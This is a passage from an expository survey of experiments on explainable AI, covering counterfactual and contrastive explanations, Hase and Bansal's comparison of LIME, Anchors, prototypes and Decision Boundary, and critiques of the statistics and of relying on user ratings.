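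*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a study that comes closer to a simulation test, in which two groups of 25 people tried to predict the decisions of a program that drives a simulated racing car. Compared with no explanation, prototypes helped people foresee when the program would fail, but didn't make them more confident overall. The benefit may not carry over to text or tables, because a driving scene may be easier to compare with a prototype than a sentence or a row of numbers is.

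## Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would make the classifier give a different output. For an income record, it might be "with two more years of education, the prediction would have been 'over $50,000'". Unlike an anchor, a counterfactual gives people at least one edit that changes the output.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this class and not that one?" When there are only two classes, a counterfactual answers it too, but with more classes it may not. If a bank's classifier can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to staff, someone whose application was refused might ask why it wasn't referred. A counterfactual that changes the result to "approve" wouldn't answer that. Contrastive explanations can also take other forms, such as a range of values or a cut-off like those in van der Waa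 and colleagues' insulin experiment.

Counterfactual explanations are different from counterfactual simulation, which is a task. In the largest experiments on counterfactual explanations, people saw the explanations and then took a forward simulation test.

### What one counterfactual leaves open

Suppose a classifier decides on loans using only the applicant's yearly income and the loan amount. It refuses someone who earns $40,000 and asks for $30,000. The explanation is that it would have approved a loan of $20,000. Suppose also that this is the most it would have approved for that person.

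The applicant now knows one point on the decision boundary, the line that separates approved applications from refused ones. Many different boundaries pass through that point. The table shows what three possible rules, all consistent with the explanation, would do with new applicants:

| New applicant | Rule A: loan is at most half of income | Rule B: loan is at most $20,000 | Rule C: income exceeds loan by at least $20,000 |
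|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $60,000, asks for $30,000 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Earns $80,000, asks for $50,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Earns $30,000, asks for $18,000 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

One counterfactual therefore isn't enough to determine the classifier's output for any of these people, but it does help people predict the output for some edits to the original application. If the applicant had asked for $15,000, most people would confidently predict "approve". That prediction assumes that a smaller loan is always easier to get, and some classifiers may refuse very small loans.

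Suppose a second counterfactual shows that the classifier would also have approved the full $30,000 if the same applicant had earned $60,000, but no less. This excludes rule B, under which no income is high enough for a $30,000 loan, and rule C, under which $50,000 would have been enough. If the boundary is a straight line, the two points determine it. But a straight boundary in a table with 12 numeric columns would take 12 such points to determine, and a neural network's boundary can be curved.

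All of this assumes the explanation gives the smallest change that works. If the program only tried loans in steps of $5,000, the cut-off could be anywhere from $20,000 to just under $25,000.

### The Decision Boundary method

Hase and Bansal wanted to include counterfactuals in their comparison of explanations for film reviews and income records. Earlier researchers had built programs that gradually alter an image until a classifier's output changes, but Hase and Bansal knew of none for classifiers of text or tables. They wrote their own, which they called Decision Boundary. It works as follows:

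1. Make 10,000 randomly altered versions of the input.
2. Run the classifier on all of them and keep the ones that get the opposite output.
3. From these, choose the version closest to the original, which is the one with the fewest edits.
4. Arrange its edits into a path that leads from the original to the chosen version one edit at a time.
5. Show people the path, with the classifier's score at each step. If there are more than four steps, show only the last four.

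The distance in step 3 is

*d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = Σ [ 1 if feature *j* differs, otherwise 0 ] + ‖*h*(*x*₁) − *h*(*x*₂)‖²

The sum runs over all the words or columns, so it counts the edits. The network represents the input internally as a list of numbers, *h*(*x*), and the last term measures how far the edits move that representation. Hase and Bansal scaled this term so that it only breaks ties. For example, a version with two edits and a last term of 0.1 has a distance of 2.1, so it is closer than a two-edit version at 2.3 or any version with three edits.

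To order the edits, the program uses the evidence margin, which is the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative". At each step it makes whichever remaining edit changes the margin least. For the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", the program found the negative version "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". With invented margins, the path might look like this:

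| Edit | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | +2.0 |
| "form" becomes "link" | +1.7 |
| "rich" becomes "unique" | +1.2 |
| "bittersweet" becomes "sappy" | −0.2 |

The path shows more than a counterfactual alone would, because a reader can see how much each edit moved the score. But it can also mislead, because the program tends to make the strongest edit last, so "sappy" seems to flip the output by itself. In this example, the change to "sappy" lowers the margin by 1.4. If it were the only edit and had the same effect, the margin would be +0.6 and the output would still be "positive", so the two weaker edits were also needed.

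The program also picks the version with the fewest edits from only the 10,000 it drew, so it may miss a single edit that flips the output. Another run could produce a different counterfactual for the same review.

In the counterfactual test, participants had to predict the output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". Like the counterfactual they had seen, this sentence replaces "bittersweet" and "rich", but it keeps "form" and replaces "human" with "devoid". Someone who thinks "teary" resembles "sappy" would correctly predict a flip to "negative", but nothing in the explanation confirms that the classifier treats the two words alike. Hase and Bansal found it difficult to tell whether the two sentences were similar in ways that mattered to the classifier. Across all explanation types, 7 of 13 answers to this item were right after participants saw explanations,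 and accuracy did not improve for any type. Decision Boundary explanations produced no clear gain in the experiment as a whole.

### Counterfactuals against "because"

Researchers have tested few of the many methods for generating counterfactuals with users. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, counted more than 100 methods and cited a review that found user tests in only 21% of 117 papers.

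They also describe mixed results from the tests that had been run. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared explanations that answered "why", "why not", "how to" and "what if" questions about a system. All four helped people predict and diagnose the system's behaviour better than no explanation did, but the "what if" kind, which is closest to a counterfactual, was not appreciably better than the others.

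Warren and colleagues compared counterfactuals with plain causal statements in a forward simulation test. Their 127 online participants tried to predict the decisions of SafeLimit, an imaginary app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. SafeLimit uses a standard blood alcohol formula rather than a trained classifier. The formula takes five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty.

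Participants first predicted the app's output for 40 people. After each answer, they saw the correct output with one of three kinds of text:

- a counterfactual, for instance that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units and not 4
- a causal statement, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"
- a description, such as "John is over the limit", for the control group

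They then predicted the output for 40 new people, without feedback or explanations. Half of the people in each set were over the limit. At the end, participants rated how satisfying the explanations were and how far they trusted the app. The accuracy figures below cover both rounds:

| Text shown | Participants | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
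| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, by 4.6 percentage points, or between three and four more correct answers out of 80. The causal group's accuracy fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. People made each prediction before they saw the explanation for that case, so they couldn't copy the answer from it, and the control group got the same feedback. This is therefore better evidence of a real benefit than most of the experiments that left explanations on screen.

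Two features of the design favour counterfactuals, however. Warren and colleagues used only cases in which changing a single feature would flip the output, so they could always write a short counterfactual. With a more complicated system, many inputs may have no such simple explanation. The counterfactuals also contained a number that the causal statements lacked. Someone who reads that John would have been under the limit with 3 units learns roughly where the cut-off is for a person like him, which "because he drank 4 units" doesn't reveal. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the "if" wording from that of the extra information.

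Participants could also answer "don't know", which didn't count as correct. If the explanations made people more willing to guess, this alone would have raised their score.

The ratings follow a different pattern from the accuracy scores. People found counterfactuals significantly more satisfying and trustworthy than causal statements, although the two groups predicted the app about equally well. People did not rate counterfactuals significantly higher on either measure than bare descriptions, which explained nothing. Causal statements got the lowest ratings, even though people who saw them predicted the app slightly more accurately than people who saw bare descriptions. A developer who chose explanations based on user ratings would drop causal statements in favour of no explanation, and this experiment gives no sign that people would then predict the app any better.

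### Yes-or-no features and numbers

Warren and colleagues also expected people to learn more easily about categorical features, which have a few fixed values, than about continuous ones such as weight. For each item in the final round, they told participants which feature to consider, with wording such as "given this person's WEIGHT". Accuracy was highest when that feature was gender, followed by stomach fullness. Between the first and second rounds, accuracy rose for those two features and stayed about the same for units, weight and drinking time.

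The improvement was similar in all three groups, so the researchers attribute it to practice rather than to the explanations. They also suspect that how many different values a feature has matters more than whether it is categorical. Drinking time had 60 different values and weight had 36, while gender and stomach fullness had two each.

The choice of items may have made the categorical features especially easy. For each gender item, Warren and colleagues picked a person for whom switching gender would flip the output. The formula gives women a higher blood alcohol level than otherwise identical men, so every woman in those items must have been over the limit and every man under it. A participant who noticed this could answer all the gender items from gender alone. Stomach fullness works the same way, since food lowers the estimate. No equally simple rule exists for weight, because whether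 75 kg is heavy enough depends on how much the person drank.

Participants who learned "women over, men under" would have predicted these items perfectly but been badly wrong about the app in general, since it would rate most women who have had one small drink as under the limit. Their higher scores may therefore be weak evidence of how well people understand categorical counterfactuals in ordinary use.

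### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Most adults know that a large amount of alcohol on an empty stomach is likely to put someone over the limit, so they can predict SafeLimit's decisions partly from common sense. Later experiments measured how much this knowledge matters by showing one group of participants SafeLimit and another group ChemSafe, an invented app that judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. ChemSafe's cases had the same numbers and logic, but "units of alcohol" became "pH" and "stomach fullness" became a technical rating that few people would recognize.

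In the first experiment, 177 people read 16 cases with explanations and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then predicted the app's output for 16 new cases. They averaged 66% correct with SafeLimit and 56% with ChemSafe. Guessing would average 50%, so participants who knew nothing about the subject learned very little from the explained cases.

People again rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal statements, but again predicted the app about equally well with either. This time, the two kinds of explanation were closely matched in content, and neither included a number. A counterfactual might read "if she had drunk more units of alcohol", and the matching causal statement "because she drank few units of alcohol". The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether either kind improved accuracy.

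Another experiment reversed all of the app's outputs and explanations, so that SafeLimit passed people who had drunk too much and failed those who hadn't. After reading 16 of these cases, 184 new participants predicted the app's output correctly 42% of the time for alcohol and 52% for chemicals. People who knew about alcohol did worse than chance and were more confident than people who saw the chemical version.

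These participants seem to have answered with the output they thought was correct, even after 16 examples of the app getting it wrong. Balanced tests are meant to expose this habit, which would have raised people's scores in the experiments where SafeLimit was always correct. The reversed app is an extreme case, because no company would sell an app that was always wrong, but it shows that prior knowledge can outweigh a short course of explanations.

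In a further experiment, 173 people said whether they would be willing to drive, or to handle the chemical, in each new case. Their decisions matched the output the app would have given somewhat more often after counterfactuals than after causal statements. This task measures whether people adopt the app's standards for their own behaviour. Counterfactuals had no such advantage when people had to predict the app's output.

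### Why a sales forecast went wrong

Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, used a contrastive explanation to show why a forecast had a large error when most forecasts didn't. They worked with Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer whose analysts were considering more complicated models for predicting each store's sales. The study's model combined many small decision trees and used 45 features of a store, such as its floor space and advertising costs.

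The researchers counted an error as large if it was above

*Q*₃ + 1.5 × (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

where *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of all errors fall. About 4% of forecasts had errors this large. To explain one of them, the program does the following:

1. Use LIME to find the five features that mattered most to the forecast.
2. Repeatedly replace the value of one of these features with a random value from its usual range, and run the model each time.
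3. Keep the altered versions for which the error is no longer large.
4. For each feature, take the average value in those versions and go one standard deviation either way. This gives a "reasonable range".
5. Show the store's actual values next to these ranges, and state whether predicted sales rise or fall as each feature increases.

In an example from Lucic and colleagues, a store had 9,628 contract hours, above the reasonable range of 4,140 to 6,565. The other four features were also above their ranges. A reader can conclude that the store was unusually large or busy compared with those for which the model forecasts well. Unlike a single counterfactual, the table gives a range of values for each feature.

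The study had 75 participants from the company and the University of Amsterdam. The 44 who saw explanations answered two forward questions, in which they used a store's values and the explanation to predict whether the forecast would have a large error, and 84.1% answered each one correctly. They also answered one counterfactual question, in which they had to say what they would change in the input to avoid the large error, and 75.0% answered correctly.

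These scores are high, but they mostly reflect people's ability to read the table. The explanation was in view, and values outside the ranges pointed to a large error. Everyone who saw the explanations got the same three questions. The 31 people in the control group didn't answer them, because early trials had shown that the questions made no sense without the explanations, so there is no baseline. Participants were also predicting whether the model would make a large mistake, which depends on actual sales as well as on the model's output.

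The ranges would be less reliable as a guide to ordinary forecasts. All five values were outside their ranges for 48% of forecasts with large errors, but also for 24% of reasonable forecasts. Out of 1,000 forecasts, about 40 would have large errors. All five values would be out of range for about 19 of those and for about 230 of the 960 reasonable forecasts. A person who predicted a large error every time all five values were out of range would therefore be right only about 8% of the time. The method was designed to explain errors after they happen, and this calculation suggests that people shouldn't use it to predict them.

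Lucic and colleagues did compare people's attitudes with those of a control group. Participants who saw the explanations agreed more strongly that they understood why the model made large errors, but they were no more likely to trust the model, support its use or think its forecasts were mostly reasonable. That may be appropriate, since explaining a mistake gives people little reason to trust a model more. But the comparison relied on people's own reports of their understanding, so it can't show whether they understood more than the control group did.

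### Counterfactual sentences

Counterfactuals are harder to generate for text because random word swaps often produce sentences no one would write. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Polyjuice* by training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on pairs of sentences in which one is an edited version of the other. The trained model writes realistic variations of a new sentence, and users can choose which part to change and how, such as by adding a negation.

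The program generates these variations without using the classifier. Researchers then run the classifier on each one and use those that change its prediction the most as explanations. Decision Boundary instead searches for the fewest edits that flip the prediction. Such small edits show people roughly where the boundary is, while edits that change the prediction a lot are more likely to reveal behaviour that people didn't expect.

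The human experiment in *Polyjuice* tested whether the selected sentences revealed something unexpected. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), people couldn't predict the model's outputs for these sentences, and Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that the sentences expose weaknesses in the model. People's poor predictions are unsurprising, since the sentences were selected for their large effect on the model. The result shows that the counterfactuals contained information people lacked. Testing whether people can use that information would require showing them the model's outputs for these sentences and then asking them to predict its outputs for new ones.

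*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether the counterfactuals that language models write about their own behaviour help an observer predict what they will do when their input changes. Five other language models acted as observers, predicting the behaviour with and without the explanation. The original explanations did not help them. After further training, the explaining models produced confident and specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. These helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones worse at predicting.

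Decision Boundary avoids this problem because it runs the classifier on every altered input before showing it. Its counterfactuals may be unhelpful, but they are true of the classifier. To check a language model's claim about what would have changed its answer, someone has to make the change and run the model again.

It isn't clear whether people would respond to the false counterfactuals as the language models did. Researchers use language models as observers because experiments with people are hard to run on a large scale, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that these observers can bypass the explanation. One that can already predict the model from the input alone may gain nothing from an explanation that would help a person. Recent tests of counterfactuals with people, such as Cau and Spano's loan experiment, have measured participants' own decisions rather than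 their predictions of the model.

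## Head-to-head comparisons of explanation types

Most of the experiments described so far tested one or two kinds of explanation, and each experiment used its own classifier, test items and participants, so their scores can't be used to rank the explanations. To compare explanations fairly, researchers have to vary only the explanation.

In a 2020 study, Hase and Bansal compared LIME, Anchors, prototypes, Decision Boundary counterfactuals and a combination of all four on film reviews and income records.

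### 29 students and 39 tests

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involve probabilities and other quantitative ideas. The results may not hold for people without this background. The students took part in person for $15 an hour, and had a short lesson on the task and their explanation method before taking a quiz. The researchers excluded two students who scored too low on the quiz and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten of the remaining 29 took a second test with a different dataset and explanation method, for a total of 39 tests.

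Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two datasets, which gave ten conditions. They assigned students to these at random until each condition had at least three complete tests, then put the remaining students in the Composite conditions, where students saw the combined explanation.

The tests had a forward part and a counterfactual part, each with one round before students saw explanations and one after. Students got 16 or 32 items in each part, depending on how much time they had. Everyone who worked on the same dataset got the same items, so no method had an easier set. Some students left early, and the analysis includes only items that a student answered both times. There were 2,166 of these responses, 1,103 from forward tests and 1,063 from counterfactual tests.

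Hase and Bansal combined the four explanations in the Composite method because they might complement each other. For this method, students saw only the final set of edits from the Decision Boundary method, without the step-by-step path. The prototypes came from a different version of the prototype network, which kept the original classifier's internal layers fixed. This was meant to make the prototypes reflect how the original classifier represents its inputs.

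### Results by data type

The first of two results tables groups the answers by dataset and combines the forward and counterfactual tests. The number after "±" is the margin of the 95% confidence interval. The *p*-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the true change were zero. Hase and Bansal count a result as significant when *p* is below .05.

| Explanation | Reviews: change in points | Income: change in points | Reviews: *p* | Income: *p* | Reviews: responses | Income: responses |
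|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | .834 | .014 | 190 | 179 |
| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | .704 | .234 | 181 | 215 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | .421 | .711 | 223 | 192 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | .756 | .271 | 230 | 182 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | .486 | .952 | 320 | 254 |

The changes are relative to the starting averages given earlier, 62.67% on reviews and 70.74% on income records, each with a margin of about 7 points. LIME on income records is the only significant result in the table. Its interval runs from about 2 to 20 points, so the true gain could be negligible or very large.

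Hase and Bansal's slides show this result as a rise from 70.74% to 81.99%. The first number is the average for all students who worked on income records, whichever method they saw, and the second is that average plus LIME's change, so the LIME group's own scores may have been somewhat different. The best result on reviews, calculated the same way, is 66.47% with Composite.

The five changes average 1.7 points on reviews and 4.7 points on income records. Without LIME, the average on income records falls to 3.1 points.

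### Results by type of test

The second table contains the same 2,166 responses, grouped by type of test, and pools reviews and income records.

| Explanation | Forward: change in points | Counterfactual: change in points | Forward: *p* | Counterfactual: *p* | Forward: responses | Counterfactual: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 | .197 | .309 | 190 | 179 |
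| Anchors | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 | .869 | .140 | 199 | 197 |
| Prototype | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 | .566 | .032 | 223 | 192 |
| Decision Boundary | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 | .876 | .667 | 205 | 207 |
| Composite | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 | .618 | .122 | 286 | 288 |

Students' initial accuracy was 69.71% (± 6.16) in the forward tests and 63.13% (± 7.87) in the counterfactual tests. Only prototypes changed accuracy significantly here, raising it by 9.53 percentage points in the counterfactual tests (interval about 1 to 18).

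The average change was 0.2 points in forward tests and 6.1 points in counterfactual tests. All five methods had a positive change in the counterfactual tests, while three had a negative one in the forward tests. This fits the idea that explanations are easier to use when people can see them than when they have to remember them. But the larger gain may also have come from students looking at the same pairs of inputs a second time in the counterfactual tests, which let them reconsider their first answers with or without help from the explanation.

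If LIME really raises accuracy by 11 points on income records, it is odd that accuracy barely changed in the Composite group, where students saw LIME's weights along with three other explanations. The extra material may have distracted them, or they may have relied on the wrong part of it. LIME's true effect may also be smaller than 11 points, or Composite's larger than zero. The experiment is too small to tell these possibilities apart.

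### Two significant results out of twenty

Hase and Bansal report their two significant results as the study's clear improvements. There are several reasons to treat them more cautiously.

One reason for caution is that each table tests ten changes. If no explanation had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one p-value below .05. The Bonferroni correction, a common safeguard, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to .005 here. LIME's p-value of .014 and Prototype's of .032 are both above that.

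The Bonferroni correction is strict, which makes real effects easier to miss. A reader who expected LIME to help with tables before seeing the data could reasonably give the p-value of .014 more weight. But neither result is strong enough to convince someone who expected no effect.

The groups were also very small. Composite got the surplus students, and the response counts suggest that the other eight conditions had about three or four each. A gain of 11.25 points on 179 responses is roughly 20 extra correct answers, or five to seven per student, so one student who understood LIME unusually well could account for a good part of it. Hase and Bansal's bootstrap resamples students as well as items, but intervals calculated from so few people tend to be too narrow.

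Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The margin of error for LIME's change on income records was 8.83 points, so the change had to be roughly that large to reach significance. If the true gain were 5 points, the study would usually have missed it, and any gain that did reach significance would have been overestimated by at least 75%. Even if LIME did help, a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller gain.

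### What the pooling hides

Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME improves both forward and counterfactual simulation on tabular data (income records). The two tables don't establish this, because neither reports LIME's result for forward tests on tabular data alone. The first table averages LIME's results over both kinds of test, and the second averages them over both kinds of data.

Very different results could lie behind those averages. Both sets of changes below are invented, and assume equal numbers of responses in each case:

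| Data | Set A: forward | Set A: counterfactual | Set B: forward | Set B: counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | +1 | +1 | +9 | −7 |
| Income records | +11 | +11 | +3 | +19 |

Both sets average +1 on reviews, +11 on income records, and +6 in each kind of test, which is close to what Hase and Bansal found for LIME. In set A, LIME helps equally with both kinds of test on income records. In set B, nearly all of its benefit on income records comes from counterfactual tests, and people hardly improve at predicting outputs for new records. This difference would matter a lot to someone who wants to know whether LIME teaches people anything they can use later.

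The same problem affects the claim that prototypes do "reliably well" in counterfactual tests on both reviews and income records. The 9.53-point gain is an average over the two datasets, so most of it could have come from just one of them.

### Prototypes and a second network

The Prototype group also differed from the others because its explanations came from a separate network, which may make different mistakes even though its accuracy is similar. So the comparison between prototypes and LIME is partly a comparison between two classifiers. If the prototype network responded to edits more consistently, students could have improved more with it even if prototypes were no better as explanations than LIME's weights.

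The before-and-after design removes some of this problem, because it measures each group against its own starting point. But Hase and Bansal estimated that starting point with a random effects model, which combines a group's own scores with those of the other groups and so moves unusually high or low averages towards the middle. This makes sense when groups of three or four people are all predicting the same classifier. It is harder to justify for the Prototype group, which predicted a different classifier, because its starting point would really differ if that classifier was easier or harder to predict.

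### Second attempts and lucky starts

No group repeated the test without explanations, so part of any gain could come from having a second attempt. For example, if a second look at the counterfactual items were worth 4 points whatever the explanation, prototypes would have added about 5.5 points, well within the margin of error. The forward tests are some evidence that repetition had little effect, since students repeated those too and their accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on average. However, reconsidering an edit with the original sentence in view is a different task from predicting the classifier's output for an unfamiliar review a second time.

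Hase and Bansal discuss a related problem, regression to the mean. A group that does badly in the first round through bad luck will probably do better in the second, even if it has learned nothing. They say the largest gains didn't come from groups with low starting scores. In each dataset and type of test, the method with the largest change started above the overall average, except in one case where it started within 1.15 points of it. The random effects model also reduces the problem, because it raises low starting scores before calculating the change.

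A group that began above average would be more likely to fall than to rise by chance, so regression to the mean can't easily explain LIME's 11-point gain. But repetition could still have raised every group's scores.

Hase and Bansal write that their results "should be considered cautiously" because the intervals are wide, and that other methods may help even though the study couldn't measure their effects precisely. They add that giving every student the same items made the comparison fairer but widened the intervals, because each additional student supplied less new information.

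Hase and Bansal also question whether the forward tests were fair to LIME and Anchors. Every group saw 16 explained examples and read them at its own speed. The tests could instead have given every group the same reading time, or every method the same computing time to produce its explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had developed ways to choose a few examples whose explanations apply to as many inputs as possible. Hase and Bansal didn't use these, because prototypes and Decision Boundary have no equivalent and it wasn't clear that the selection would work for text. LIME and Anchors might have done better with examples chosen this way.

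### Which method did best?

Each *p*-value in the tables compares a method with no change, so the tables do not establish a ranking, even though LIME comes first on income records and prototypes come first in counterfactual tests. To show that one method is better than another, a study has to test the difference between them.

A rough test is possible with the published intervals. The largest gap between two methods in either table is the one between LIME and Composite on income records, 11.25 − 0.33, or 10.92 points. If the two groups' errors are unrelated, the margin for the difference is

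√(8.83² + 10.30²) ≈ 13.6

The interval for the difference therefore runs from about −3 to 25, which includes zero. In counterfactual tests, prototypes beat Decision Boundary by 7.05 points, but the margin of error is about 14.4. No other gap between two methods on the same data or the same type of test exceeds its margin of error either. This calculation may overstate the margins somewhat, because all the groups answered the same items and an unusual set of items would have affected them similarly. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that any of the five methods is better than any other.

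Other experiments give some support to LIME's result on tabular data. In the CoAX study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, which included Adult income records, people who had trained with feature weights later made better predictions. The evidence is less favourable on text, where accuracy fell with LIME in Schoenegger and colleagues' forward test.

Two other studies are less useful for ranking methods. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) used the before-and-after forward test with a model that detects unusual reviews. Participants studied 20 examples and predicted the model's output for 10 new reviews. They already matched the model quite often without explanations, which left little room for improvement. *Proto-lm* (2023) compared prototypes with LIME and two gradient methods by counting how often workers could reproduce a language model's outputs. But the workers saw explanations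 of those same outputs, which can reveal the answer.

### Ratings from 1 to 7

Tests like these are slow and expensive, and asking people which explanations they find good would be much easier. Hase and Bansal checked whether that would work. Students rated each explanation they saw from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Hase and Bansal told them to judge whether the explanation showed the reasons for the output, even if the output was wrong.

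| Explanation | Reviews: average rating | Income records: average rating |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 ± 1.47 | 5.36 ± 0.63 |
| Anchors | 3.86 ± 0.59 | 4.99 ± 0.71 |
| Prototype | 4.45 ± 1.02 | 4.20 ± 0.82 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.85 ± 0.60 | 4.61 ± 1.14 |
| Composite | 4.47 ± 0.58 | 5.10 ± 1.04 |

LIME and Composite had the highest average ratings on both datasets, and most methods got higher ratings on income records than on reviews. Individual ratings varied a lot, with standard deviations between 1.4 and 2.1 on a seven-point scale.

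Students seem to have mostly followed the instruction to ignore whether the model's output was right. Their average ratings for explanations of correct and wrong outputs were 4.44 and 4.12 on reviews, and 5.09 and 4.64 on income records. Hase and Bansal report neither difference as significant, but the intervals on income records barely overlap, so students may have rated explanations slightly lower when the model was wrong.

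The ratings of individual methods only sometimes match their changes in accuracy. On income records, LIME had the highest rating and the largest gain in accuracy, but Composite had the second-highest rating and almost no gain. Prototypes did best in counterfactual tests but had the lowest rating on income records.

To look for a connection in individual answers, Hase and Bansal used the second round of the counterfactual test, in which students rated an explanation and then used it to predict the output for an edited input. They fitted a logistic regression that estimated the chance of a correct prediction from the rating. These are the 95% intervals for the difference in accuracy that goes with a higher rating:

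| Data | Responses | Difference in ratings | Difference in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 640 | From 4 to 5 | −2.9 to +5.2 |
| Reviews | 640 | From a student's average to one standard deviation above it | −3.9 to +12.2 |
| Income records | 515 | From 4 to 5 | −2.6 to +5.3 |

The second row adjusts for some students giving higher ratings than others. All three intervals include zero, so the study found no evidence that higher-rated explanations help people more.

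Hase and Bansal note that they haven't ruled out a connection between ratings and accuracy. Their intervals allow for a fairly strong one. If each extra point on the rating scale went with 5 more points of accuracy, accuracy would be about 20 points higher for an explanation rated 6 than for one rated 2, and ratings would be quite useful. The data are equally compatible with ratings being slightly misleading.

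Other experiments strengthen the case against relying on ratings. People sorted recipes much better with prototypes but didn't prefer them, and how well people felt they understood the insulin program was unrelated to how well they predicted its advice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that people's opinions of a system that helped them make decisions didn't predict how well they performed with it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested language models' explanations of their own answers and found no correlation between how plausible people judged an explanation to be and how precisely it let them predict the model's other answers.

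Buçinca and colleagues also found that evaluations with proxy tasks, which are simplified substitutes for real decisions, didn't predict the results of evaluations with the decisions themselves. Simulation is a proxy task, so the explanation that does best in a simulation test may be the wrong choice for someone who has to make a decision with the model's help.

### Four explanations in a larger experiment

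Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, mainly compared how well explanations helped people make decisions, but also tested how well people understood the model. Their experiment was far larger than Hase and Bansal's. In it, 782 participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 judged whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

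On each subject, one group saw the model's predictions without explanations. The others saw one of four kinds:

- feature importance, which shows how much the model relies on each column overall
- feature contribution, which shows how far each column pushed this particular prediction, as LIME and SHAP do
- nearest neighbours, which are similar records from the training data
- counterfactuals

If Wang and Yin divided participants evenly, each group had about 156 people in the recidivism task and 112 in the forest task, compared with three or four in most of Hase and Bansal's conditions.

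Participants worked through 32 cases, including some on which the model was confident and some on which it wasn't. For each case they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and then gave a final answer. A survey at the end tested their understanding of the model. According to *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022), the survey asked them to guess what the model would predict for a given defendant (forward simulation), pick the features that most and least influenced the model's predictions, and say how a change in one feature would affect those predictions.

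Some displays fit these questions better than others. A chart of feature importance shows which column matters most, but not whether a higher value makes "will reoffend" more or less likely. Feature contributions show the direction of each feature's effect for one person, and someone who has seen 32 of them can probably work out which columns usually have large effects. A counterfactual might show that the model would have changed its prediction if a defendant had had two fewer prior arrests, which answers a question about that feature but not about the others. With nearest neighbours, people have to work everything out by comparing records. A total score for understanding would therefore depend on how many questions of each type the survey contained.

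Feature contributions were also easier to learn from because the model was a logistic regression, in which a prior arrest adds the same amount to every defendant's total. In a neural network, that amount may vary between defendants, so a participant who applied one defendant's weights to another could mispredict the model's output.

Wang and Yin judged the explanations by three aims: helping people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. They mainly concluded that the explanations had very different effects on the two topics. The longer journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, adds a third experiment and a more complex model. It reports that many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims on topics people knew little about. On more familiar topics, feature contribution achieved more of the aims, even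 with the more complex model, so its advantage didn't depend entirely on the simplicity of logistic regression.

The result for unfamiliar subjects is more informative about simulation, because an explanation that achieved none of the three aims must have failed to improve people's understanding of the model, even with more than a hundred people per group. The result for feature contribution is a count of aims achieved, and two of the three aims concern uncertainty and trust, so it can't be compared with LIME's 11.25 points on income records. Still, both studies favour weights for single predictions on tabular data about people, which is some reason to take Hase and Bansal's result seriously despite its weak statistics.

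Chen, Feng and colleagues give a reason to distinguish understanding from trust. They reviewed 32 experiments and found that every measure of understanding concerned the right answer, the model's output, or whether the model was wrong. Most explanations are derived from the model alone, so they can help people learn what it outputs, but people need some knowledge of the subject to recognize its mistakes.

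A chart might show that a defendant's age pushed the prediction strongly towards "will not reoffend". A participant can use this to predict the model's output for another defendant of the same age. To judge whether the model is wrong about the first defendant, the participant needs some idea of how age relates to reoffending. Most people have such an idea, even if it is partly mistaken, but few know how soil or elevation affects which trees grow in a forest. In their own experiments, Chen, Feng and colleagues found that participants agreed with a model's predictions more often when the researchers removed the information participants needed to apply their own intuitions.

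## Letting people edit the input

Most of the explanations described so far don't let people test their guesses about the classifier. A highlighted phrase such as "my family" suggests that the classifier associates it with fake hotel reviews, but doesn't show what would happen without it. If people can edit the review, they can replace "my family and I" with "we" and see whether the classifier's confidence falls. If it stays the same, their guess was wrong and they can try another word.

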